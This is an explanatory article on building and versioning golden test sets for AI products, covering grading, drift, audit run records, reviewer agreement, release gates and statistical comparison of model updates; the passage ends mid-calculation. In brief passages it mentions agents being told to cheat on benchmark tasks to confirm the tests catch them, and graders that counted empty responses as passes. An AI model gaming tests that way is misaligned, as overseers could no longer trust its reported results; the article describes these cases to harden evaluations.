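# Versioned golden sets for AI systems: how they are built, how they drift and how they support audit

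## What a golden set is and what can drift

A golden set is a reviewed collection of test inputs, with trusted answers or grading rules, that an organisation keeps fixed to compare results over time. Teams that build products on AI models rerun the set whenever they change part of the product, such as the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. If the new version does about as well as the old one, they release it. Internal reviewers, and sometimes regulators, later receive the stored scores as evidence that the product works. How far a steady score supports that conclusion depends on what the set contains, what else went into the score, and what has changed outside the test since someone wrote the answers.

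### One test case, from input to stored result

OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a help desk that wants a language model to sort support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. One ticket is about a monitor that won't turn on. To turn this ticket into a test case, a team has to write down more than its text. The input and the categories below are OpenAI's; the other entries are hypothetical.

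| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "My monitor won't turn on - help!" |
| Expected answer | Hardware |
| Grading rule | Output must equal the expected answer exactly |
| Source | Help-desk log; two support engineers agreed on the label |
| Date | Label checked on 3 March 2026 |

Suppose the team has 100 such tickets. The harness is the code that presents the tickets to the system and collects the outputs. The system under test is everything that shapes an output: the model, prompt, settings, retrieved documents, tools and surrounding code. For the monitor ticket, the system returns "Hardware".

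A grader then decides whether the output passes. For the monitor ticket, a one-line program that compares two strings is enough. For a free-text reply, the grader might be a person or a second language model working from written criteria (a model judge). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that programs are cheap and reproducible but reject valid answers in an unexpected form, that model judges can handle open-ended answers but vary between runs and need calibration against people, and that expert graders are slow and expensive. Even for the monitor ticket, an exact-match program would reject "Hardware." because of the full stop.

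The team then compares the new results with the baseline, the stored result of an earlier version. Only a case-by-case comparison reveals every regression, meaning a case that was right before and is wrong now. For example, suppose the old version passed 94 tickets, and the new version fixes three old failures but breaks three tickets that used to pass. The new version also passes 94 tickets, but it has three regressions.

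A release gate is a rule that blocks a change when its results miss a set threshold. The gate can use a different metric from the one the team is trying to improve. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that filters false alarms from a scanner for passwords and keys left in code. The team wanted better precision, the share of alerts that concern real secrets. But a change could go forward only if recall, the share of real secrets that still raise an alert, stayed within a preset limit, because hiding a leaked key does more harm than one extra alert. Finally, the team stores a run record with the versions, settings and outputs behind the score. The software and procedure for all these steps make up the evaluation pipeline.

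Some engineers would not put a hard gate on every change. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write that a suite exists mainly to give confidence that a change did not make an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps) worse. But they advise against blocking a code change on a single run, because model outputs vary, and prefer to watch pass rates over batches of runs. Their disagreement with engineers who favor hard gates is more about noise than about purpose, and statistical tests can settle much of it.

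The word "harness" has two meanings, which causes confusion in audit documents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it for the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around a model. Anthropic calls that layer an agent harness or scaffold, and reserves "evaluation harness" for the test code. The scaffold ships with the product, so it is part of the system under test.

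### Where the term comes from

The term "gold" comes from information retrieval. In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon's group at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, assembled a fixed collection of documents, a list of queries and human judgements of which documents were relevant to which query, so that they could compare rival indexing methods on the same test. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST started in 1992, applied the method to collections too large to judge in full, so assessors judged only a pool of the top results from the participating systems. Under the usual scoring, a later system that finds a relevant document outside the pool gets no credit for it. Golden sets have the same weakness because a trusted answer reflects what the reviewers had in front of them.

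In software engineering, a "golden master" test records an existing program's output and flags any later difference. Nobody has to decide whether the old output was right, so the test is useful for old code without a specification, but it detects changes rather than errors. Golden sets for AI combine the human judgement used in retrieval with the software practice of rerunning tests and comparing results. If a team fills its set with its current model's answers and approves them at a glance, the set has the same limitation as a golden master test.

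The term "golden set" is currently used loosely. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes it as a "living, authoritative reference" of what a company's best experts consider good. Commey's *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes 50 to 200 inputs with known-good outputs or annotated properties, kept under version control and small enough to run at every change. Keeping a set "living" conflicts with keeping it fixed. The usual solution is to number the versions, so that cases stay frozen within a version and can be added or corrected between versions.

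### Offline tests, live monitoring and public benchmarks

A team runs a golden set offline, without real users, and can do so before every release under controlled conditions. Monitoring live use shows what people actually ask, but it reveals faults only after they have reached users, and usually there is no right answer to grade against. GitHub found that a dismissed alert might mean a false alarm, or that the developer had replaced the leaked key, accepted the risk, or just wanted to unblock some work, all of which look alike in the product's logs. Live data can therefore supply new inputs for a golden set, but somebody still has to establish the right answers.

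Public benchmarks are also fixed collections with grading rules, but people use them to compare models from different makers, while a golden set tests one product against its own requirements. OpenAI makes this distinction between "frontier evals", which its researchers use on models, and the dozens of "contextual evals" that its internal teams have written for particular products and workflows. A model can do well on frontier evals and still mishandle a company's refund policy.

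Official guidance has mostly addressed benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of measurement bodies, excludes building one's own evaluations and interpreting results, the two things a company with its own golden set most needs help with. Benchmarks are still useful evidence about golden sets because their maintainers publish their changes and the effects on scores.

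### Four things that can move a score

A score depends on the system, the golden set, the grader and the harness. Saying only that "the model scored 94" can mislead when any of the four has changed.

The system can drift even when the model stays the same. Commey ran two small open models under five prompts, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5, adding generic rules to the user prompt raised the passes on extracting structured data from 4 to 22, but cut the passes on answering from supplied sources with citations from 26 to 9. A team testing only extraction would have recorded a clear improvement. Commey wrote the prompts and the tests, generated many cases from templates and ran each case once per prompt, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in products. Still, the fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

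Both the scaffold and the grading changed in one episode on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team that runs the leaderboard, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The team then checked the remaining failures by hand, accepted answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected on eight tasks, and dropped a ninth task because the dataset it needed was no longer online. This raised the score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% against 51% with the standard scaffold on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The grading faults went unnoticed while the best agents solved about a fifth of the tasks,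 and were found once an agent was strong enough to reach correct answers in ways the benchmark's makers had not foreseen.

The set can change even when its owners freeze it. Terminal-Bench (2026) gives agents command-line tasks. Its maintainers had pinned the software images for version 2.0, but the tasks had internet access, and in nine of them something outside had changed since release. Other tasks allowed too little computing power for a valid solution, or had instructions that contradicted their tests. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query but the tests checked for Spark SQL. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and one pairing of scaffold and model gained 12.1 points. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on both versions and found the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The repairs therefore matter little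 for choosing between agents, but they can matter for a release gate, which usually depends on the level of a score. A product stuck below a 70% threshold on the old version might clear it on the new one without having changed.

The harness includes the machines it runs on, and giving them more resources can make a test easier even when its tasks don't change. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied the computing resources while keeping the model, test code and tasks the same. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the settings with the least and most resources. Up to about three times the recommended level, extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with heavier methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages.

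Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this dependence. A change in the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed, so old outputs no longer count and the benchmark must be rerun. A change in the second means that only the grader has changed, so the stored outputs are still usable but must be regraded. A change in the third means that old results remain valid.

### When the score stays still

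A change in the score at least prompts someone to look for the cause. But the score can also stay at 94 while the product gets worse for its users, even when the pipeline is working correctly.

Users' inputs can move. Suppose the 100 tickets comprise 60 about hardware, 30 about software and 10 others, and the system gets 59, 28 and 7 of them right. That makes 94. A year later the help desk receives far more tickets of the miscellaneous kind, and the live mix is 30% hardware, 30% software and 40% other. If the system is exactly as good at each kind as before, its expected accuracy on live tickets is

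0.30 × 59/60 + 0.30 × 28/30 + 0.40 × 7/10 = 0.855,

or 85.5%. The golden set still gives 94, since it weights each kind of ticket by last year's mix. The real figure could be lower still, because new tickets may concern products that did not exist when the team chose its cases, and because the 70% for "other" rests on ten examples.

Correct answers can also change. Suppose the company hands its monitors over to a leasing firm in September, and tickets about dead monitors now belong under "Other". The golden set still lists "Hardware" as the correct answer, so a system that follows the new rule fails the case while an outdated one passes, and the release gate may well block the correction. For this reason, Commey recommends reviewing reference answers periodically, especially when the information is time-sensitive. Anthropic notes the same problem for research agents, whose source material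 changes constantly.

Drift is any change over time in the system, the world, the users' inputs or the grading standard that alters what a score means. Two changes can cancel out, as when a model improves while its graders grow stricter, so a steady score is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### What an auditor can ask

An auditor usually arrives after the test and works from a stored score and a claim about the product. Commey calls an evaluation auditable when a reader can trace each type of failure to the tests that cover it, the versioned materials behind those tests, and evidence that the metrics work. In practice, the auditor needs to ask whether anyone can reproduce the score, whether the golden set represents real use, and whether the test could have failed.

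To reproduce a result, an auditor needs the exact versions of the system, golden set, grader and harness. Even then, the auditor should expect scores to vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of real software bugs and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. A rerun that differs from the recorded score by two points therefore does not discredit the record. Sometimes a rerun is impossible because a provider has changed a hosted model without renaming it or has withdrawn it. If the original outputs were stored, the auditor can still repeat the grading, but not the test itself.

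Representativeness is harder to establish from documents alone. GitHub's model had to judge one flagged string inside real code, and a more suspicious-looking string nearby could mislead it. Test examples with a single candidate each would have missed that fault and produced a better score. GitHub eventually cut false alarms by 95% on its offline data, which it treated as grounds for a controlled trial with live traffic, not as proof of how the system would behave there. The usual advice also contains a conflict. Commey wants test sets to mirror production inputs but also wants golden sets to favour coverage of known failures. A set weighted towards hard cases is good at catching regressions, but its pass rate does not estimate how often users get a wrong answer. An auditor can use the "source" field of each case to tell which kind of set this is.

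The help desk's test could have failed, since a program that always answers "Hardware" would score 60 on its set, well short of 94. On a set made only of hardware tickets, that program would score 100. Anthropic had a similar problem when testing web search in its Claude app. A set containing only questions that require a search rewards a model that searches for everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from its own knowledge. A pass is also weaker evidence if the answers were in the model's training data, or if engineers rewrote the prompt until that case passed. Mullen and Gunderman describe automating such rewriting, using the rest of the suite to guard against damage elsewhere. The guard cases still carry some independent weight after that, while the target case mainly confirms that the rewriting worked. Graders can also be faulty. TauBench, a benchmark for customer-service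 agents, once counted empty responses as successes, according to the CORE-Bench post. An auditor can easily check for that fault by running a system that returns nothing and seeing whether the score drops sharply.

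## Building and versioning a set for a language-model product

An auditor can find out where a case came from and who labelled it only if the team wrote this down while building the set. GitHub's account of its secret-scanning filter covers the whole process, from the product decision to the regression runs, but omits some numbers an auditor would want, including the size of the dataset and the recall limit.

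The team began with the product decision, which required better precision within the recall limit, as well as acceptable latency, cost, reliability and fit with the production system. GitHub uses two hypothetical experiments to show that the recall limit takes priority over gains in precision. The first raises precision a lot but breaks the limit, so it does not go forward. The second goes forward because it raises precision moderately and stays within the limit. A team that averaged precision and recall might have chosen the first.

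The ranking also affects what the set has to contain. Recall depends only on the real secrets in the set. A set with 1,000 false alarms and ten real keys would measure it badly, because each missed key would lower recall by ten percentage points.

### Choosing the cases

Most sets start from real inputs, sampled by type. In Commey's example, the set for a customer-support product has 40% order inquiries, 25% return requests, 20% product questions, 10% complaints and 5% off-topic messages. The team draws cases at random within each type and notes which weeks they came from. Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* describes how the company replaced hand-curated sets with samples of real merchant conversations and based its grading criteria on what it saw in them.

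A random sample will usually miss rare events. If one ticket in 2,000 reports a security breach, a sample of 100 tickets has about a 5% chance of including one. The team therefore has to add such cases deliberately, along with past failures. Anthropic suggests taking failures from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that affect users most. Commey also recommends "hard negatives", inputs that resemble an existing case but need a different answer. For example, a shop may have different return policies for damaged items and for items the customer no longer wants, and a system that matches on the word "return" will confuse them.

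These additions distort the overall pass rate, so the team should tag each case as sampled, past failure, high-harm or synthetic, and report results for the sampled cases separately.

Langfuse's *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from an evaluation software company, recommends removing near-duplicates because twenty phrasings of one question give that question twenty times the weight. This is good advice for cases a team adds by hand, but repeats in the random sample may reflect real traffic, and removing them would make a common question look rare.

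Synthetic cases can cover inputs that are scarce or that a company is not allowed to store. GitHub wrote some in which the flagged string appeared near other credential-like values, in test code, or without its usual context. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, the company had GPT-4 write test cases for an earlier detector, based on existing alerts in open-source projects. However, a synthetic list of credential strings can test whether a model recognises common formats, but not whether it can judge a string inside real code.

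Large synthetic sets can also contain less variety than their size suggests. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) found that 7% of summaries were unique among 4,000 support tickets generated from templates, against 40% among 500 written with a language model. Part of that gap comes from sample size, because the share of repeats tends to grow with the sample, but the 4,000 template tickets still had fewer than 300 different summaries. Maiorano also warns that generated cases may lean towards the style of the model that wrote them. If a related model is being tested, the set may be easier for it than real tickets.

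### Labelling and agreement

In Langfuse's workflow, an expert usually creates the expected answer by correcting the product's own output. This is fast, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first is likely to accept it, which brings back the weakness of the golden master test. It is safer to have two people label each case without seeing the system's answer or each other's. Shopify has at least three product experts label each conversation. Anthropic considers a task good when two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

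Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers label 100 flagged strings, with these hypothetical results:

| | B: real secret | B: false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real secret | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: false alarm | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 strings. But two people who each called 15% of strings real at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

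κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. In this example p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so κ = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. If both reviewers had called half the strings real, the same 90% agreement would have given a κ of 0.80. According to Commey, people commonly treat values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, while a value below 0.4 suggests that the labelling instructions are ambiguous.

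The reviewers' kappa in the example just clears 0.6, but their disagreements could still decide whether a release goes ahead. Of the 20 strings that at least one reviewer called real secrets, they agreed on only ten. A model that catches those ten and suppresses the other ten has 100% recall if the disputed strings are false alarms, but 50% if they are real secrets. A team with a recall limit therefore needs to examine the disputed strings as well as kappa.

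A third expert can settle a dispute when one reviewer made a mistake or lacked knowledge. The team should keep the two original labels and record the reason for the final one. Other disputes arise because nobody has decided what the product should do, such as when reviewers disagree about whether an expired key counts as a secret. Voting on each case would hide the problem, so the product owner has to make a rule for reviewers to apply to every similar case. GitHub treats repeated ambiguity in one domain as a possible sign that the product policy needs to be clearer.

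Dropping disputed cases makes the set easier than real use. A set can meet both Anthropic's call for unambiguous tasks and GitHub's wish to keep real ambiguity in its data if the input can be confusing but the required response is settled. For an unclear string, the right response might be to keep the alert and let the developer decide.

The team should also test each case before admitting it. Anthropic recommends a reference solution, a known output that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes automated checks that the reference solution receives full marks and that an agent that does nothing receives none. The maintainers also instruct an agent to cheat and check that it fails.

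Graders need checking as well. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* reports that early metrics based on similarity to a reference text gave high scores to answers with no source or with invented file names. Dropbox turned to model judges, which can check for these faults but also make mistakes. A team can compute kappa between a judge and its human reviewers, as it does between two people. Shopify's first judge had a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. After revision it reached 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the human reviewers.

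Model judges can also help with labelling. GitHub suggests letting a judge process clear, low-risk cases and sending people the cases where it is unsure, disagrees with the existing label or could cause serious harm by being wrong. People should still review a sample of the judge's confident verdicts, because a judge and the system under test can agree for the wrong reason.

### Holding back some of the cases

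Developers who read the failed cases and rewrite the prompt until those cases pass will end up with a prompt that suits those particular cases. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with a popular public leaderboard. People fine-tuned models to match its format, down to the separator characters, instead of improving the abilities it was meant to measure.

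The usual protection is to hide part of the set from developers. The team should split the set before anyone starts tuning, and should keep near-duplicates and tickets from the same customer on the same side so that developers don't in effect see the hidden cases. Maiorano divided two public ticket collections 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, using a fixed random seed. He then froze a subset of the test set for release checks and stored the seed, the counts and the source in a manifest so anyone can recreate the split.

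Someone outside the development team runs the hidden cases before a release and reports only the totals. If the product scores 96% on the visible part and 85% on the hidden part, the developers have probably overfitted to the visible cases, although chance can also produce such a gap when the hidden part is small. If a developer reads a hidden failure in order to fix it, the team has to move that case to the visible part and replace it with a new hidden one.

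GitHub does not mention a hidden part of its set. Its 95% reduction in false alarms came after repeated evaluation and targeted error analysis, so if the team measured it on the same data, the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The product may still have improved a great deal, but the result is better evidence about known kinds of failure than about new ones. Wakabayashi writes in *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* that the evaluation is continuing on larger datasets and live traffic, which would help to show whether the improvement extends to new kinds of failure.

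### Reading the errors

GitHub's team reviewed samples of false positives and false negatives and sorted them by likely source: the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. The repair depended on the source. If the model had judged the wrong string, the team looked at the prompt or at how it presented the input. If evidence was missing, the team looked at the code that gathers context, and if a label was wrong, it cleaned the data. Reviewing dozens or hundreds of examples this way takes time, but it gives engineers a specific fault to work on.

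Reviewers should also read some of the passes. A team that checks only failures will find correct answers that the grader rejected, but never wrong answers that the grader accepted, so its corrections can only raise the score.

After each repair, GitHub reran the evaluation against a known baseline and changed one major variable at a time. The team tested a prompt revision and a model upgrade separately before combining them, because if both change at once and precision rises, it is unclear which one helped or whether one did harm. The team also kept old configurations so it could return to them.

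### Version rules

Each case needs a permanent identifier that the team never reuses. If the team rewrites an input so that it tests something else, the new version should get a new identifier. Langfuse advises archiving retired cases instead of deleting them, so that old results remain interpretable.

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file. Changing even one space produces a different hash. The team can hash each case and then hash the list of case hashes, which gives one fingerprint for the whole set. If the records of two runs contain the same fingerprint, the runs used the same stored cases. But a hash detects changes only in the material it was computed from. Nine Terminal-Bench tasks changed because of something on the internet, which a hash of the task files would not have detected.

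Unlike a hash, a version number can show whether an edit matters. Under Terminal-Bench's versioning scheme, maintainers reuse, regrade or rerun old results. The rules below adapt that scheme to a product's golden set at version 2.1.0.

| Edit | What to do with old results | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Typo corrected in a reviewer's note | Reuse them | 2.1.1 |
| Label changed | Regrade the stored outputs for that case | 2.2.0 |
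| Grader changed | Regrade all stored outputs | 2.2.0 |
| Typo corrected in text the model reads | Rerun that case | 3.0.0 |
| Cases added | Run the baseline on the new cases, or compare only the shared ones | 3.0.0 |
| Time limit or tools changed | Rerun everything | 3.0.0 |

If a team corrects its grader without regrading the baseline, a worse product can look better. Suppose the baseline passed 180 of 200 cases, and six of its failures were right answers marked wrong for a stray full stop. With the grader repaired, the baseline scores 186 and a new version of the product scores 183. The new version is three cases worse, but it would appear three cases better against the stored score of 180.

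There is a public precedent for rerunning a case because of a typo. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks on language models. Contributors give each task a version number, raise it at any breaking change and add a line to a changelog, as the project's *Your First Task* explains. One of the tasks is the multiple-choice benchmark *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, or MMLU. According to its changelog, version 1 switched to the original implementation, and version 2 added a missing newline to the description, which the model reads before the questions.

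Nobody has published how much the newline changed MMLU scores, but larger format changes can greatly affect scores. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model, on the science questions in ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4% with a fill-in format and 26.5% when the prompt listed lettered options, about what guessing would achieve. Newer models may well cope better with format changes, but a team can find out only by rerunning the test.

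Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out a different scheme for a public library of more than 200 tasks. Each version has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable, and the letter changes when old commands may no longer work. The scheme is simple to apply, but the number does not show whether regrading would be enough or a full rerun is needed.

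The changelog records what changed between versions. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes and made the processor and memory settings configurable. A newer model tested on 4-B may beat an older one tested on 3-A just because it had more time. The guide recommends running both models on the same version, which is a simple form of bridge run.

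Two results can share a version number and still not be comparable, although Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats a matching number as enough. Two runs of MLE-Bench 4-B can use different amounts of memory, and Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench found that computing resources alone can move a score by several points. A contributor may also edit the task and forget to raise the version number. Comparing hashes would reveal the edit, but settings such as memory have to be in the run record.

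### A complete run record

GitHub recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and system configuration for every run. An auditor needs a little more, especially the outputs and the reason for the decision. The hypothetical record below covers the help desk's new version, whose rewritten prompt fixes three tickets and breaks three others.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | HD-RUN-0042, 20 March 2026, 14:05 UTC |
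| Purpose | Compare prompt 8 with prompt 7; no other change |
| Model | Provider's dated model name, "example-model-2026-02-11" |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most 20 output tokens |
| Prompt | Version 8, hash 4be1… |
| Documents and tools | None |
| Product code | Commit a91f3c |
| Golden set | Helpdesk-routing 1.2.0; 100 cases; hash c07d… |
| Grader | Exact match, ignoring final punctuation; commit 77e0b2 |
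| Harness | Version 3.4; one attempt per case; 30-second limit; no retries |
| Machine | 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory |
| Baseline | HD-RUN-0039, prompt 7, same set, grader and harness |
| Outputs | One line per case with identifier, raw output, verdict and time taken; file hash e52a… |
| Errors | No timeouts or failed calls |
| Score | 94 of 100: hardware 58/60, software 29/30, other 7/10 |
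| Baseline score | 94 of 100: hardware 59/60, software 28/30, other 7/10 |
| Fixed | HD-0066, HD-0083, HD-0097 |
| Regressions | HD-0012, HD-0071, HD-0094 |
| Gate | At least 93 passes, and every high-harm case must pass |
| Decision | Blocked: HD-0071, a suspected break-in, went to Other. Decided by the help-desk product owner |

The stored outputs are the most useful part of the record because the team can regrade them without calling the model again. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues built an option into lm-evaluation-harness that saves outputs and per-case scores. The outputs may contain personal data from the tickets, so the team also has to decide who can read them and for how long.

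A record should also state how the pipeline combines verdicts into a score, which published reports often omit. Biderman and colleagues point out that the MMLU result changes by several percentage points depending on whether the program averages over all questions or over the 57 subjects.

### Release gates in automated builds

Software teams usually have a build server that tests every proposed code change before it is merged into the main version. The same server can run a golden set. It starts the system with the proposed change, runs the cases and compares the results with the baseline. If the results break the gate's rule, the server rejects the change.

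Anthropic distinguishes regression sets from capability sets. A regression set contains tasks the product already handles. The product should pass almost all of them, so any drop in the pass rate deserves attention. A capability set contains tasks the product still struggles with, so its pass rate starts low. Only the regression set makes sense as a gate. Once the product reliably passes a capability task, the team can move it to the regression set.

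Maiorano tested a gate by making prompts worse on purpose. On two collections of support tickets, one altered prompt shifted how the model routed tickets, and another removed safety rules such as the ban on asking for passwords. Each run used 60 tickets. The gate blocked all four combinations of prompt and collection, even though routing accuracy rose in three of them. With the safety rules removed, accuracy on the customer-support tickets rose from 28% to 35%, while the share of replies that complied with policy fell from 97% to zero. A gate based on accuracy alone would have let that prompt through, which is a good reason to have a separate, strict rule on serious harm.

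The fourth result is less reassuring because the gate blocked the routing change on the IT tickets, which lowered policy compliance only from 93.3% to 91.5%, a difference of one or two tickets. A gate that sensitive would probably stop many harmless changes. Maiorano tested it only on prompts he had deliberately made worse, so the experiment does not show how often that would happen.

Changes to the golden set need their own approval step. Otherwise, a developer whose change breaks a case can make the build pass by editing the expected answer. To prevent this, the team can require someone who did not work on the change to approve any edit to a label or grader, with a changelog entry that gives the reason. Domain experts are the natural reviewers. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team handle the infrastructure while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the tasks.

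### How many cases

A set that runs on every change has to be small enough that developers do not avoid it. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects that a small set can detect. Langfuse recommends running tens to low hundreds of cases on each proposed change and having up to 1,000 in the full set, which can run overnight or before a release.

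Commey says that a set of 50 to 200 cases is large enough to detect regressions with statistical confidence, but elsewhere estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes about 400 to 600 cases per version. Both can be true if the regressions are large, like the fall from 26 passes to 9 in his experiment. A smaller set can catch a known fault if it contains a case for that fault, but it cannot show that overall quality has stayed within a few points.

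Small sets are even less reliable for individual types of input. With the customer-support proportions above, a set of 100 would contain five off-topic messages, and a single failure would lower the pass rate for that type by 20 percentage points. The team can add more off-topic cases and weight the results to match the real proportions.

A small set gives little information about how often the product fails in use. Commey says that his suites, with 30 cases per task, "are not sized to estimate production reliability". The same is true of most sets that run on every change, because their size depends on how long developers will wait for the results.

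## Telling a real change from noise when the model is updated

When a supplier releases a new version of a model, a team can rerun its golden set with everything else unchanged. Any difference in the score then comes from the new model or from chance, and the team has to work out which.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June version of GPT-4 did far worse at saying whether a number was prime, but in the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite".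 Because the original set contained only primes, this change in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as a program that always answers "composite". The March version's 84.0% is harder to reconcile with the critics' finding that it was guessing too. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognize.

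The dispute over code was about format. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started to put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised these marks without checking whether the code was right. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The update would therefore have broken a product that ran the output directly but improved one that removed the marks first.

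Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability and its behaviour. If only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a more tolerant parser may fix the product. If the model has lost the capability, the team probably needs a different model.

### Cases lost and gained

An average also doesn't show how many answers changed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones.

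Some answers change by chance, even when the model stays the same. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong in six updates of open models on six public benchmarks. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the new model got 277 of the old model's 951 correct answers wrong, while gaining about 260 new correct ones. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points,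 yet the new model lost 365 of 1,245 correct answers. These models answered without reasoning and got fewer than half the questions right, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that both Qwen models handled well, the new model lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

If a team could predict which cases an update would break, it could check only those. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and how much its output probabilities differed from the old model's. They measured how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen case that the update broke as riskier than one that stayed correct, where guessing scores 0.5. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.42 for one update on a programming benchmark. Shifts in probability helped more often on code and hard maths, but no signal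 worked best everywhere. The high MMLU-Pro scores also applied only to questions the old model was known to have answered correctly; across all questions, confidence scored about 0.6.

The study also tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials. It covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and some of its programming comparisons include fewer than 20 lost cases. The signals also require access to a model's internals, which commercial suppliers mostly withhold. Because of these limits, a team has to rerun the whole set for now.

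The type of task may help distinguish a real change from noise. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and authentication functions stayed mostly stable, but tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, often went wrong. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early. Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend a separate threshold for each type of risk, such as 95% for database code and 100% for valid formatting.

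Chishti and colleagues ran an exploratory test by hand through Claude's web interface, which does not show the exact model version. They compared small models with large ones as well as old models with new ones. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but with so few runs the difference could also have been ordinary variation.

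### Testing the difference

Suppose a team has 200 cases. The old model passes 180 and the new one passes 168. The team compares the verdicts case by case:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Old model fails | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The 176 cases on which the models got the same verdict do not show which is better. That leaves 24 cases, 18 lost and 6 gained. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test calculates how often 24 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

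p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

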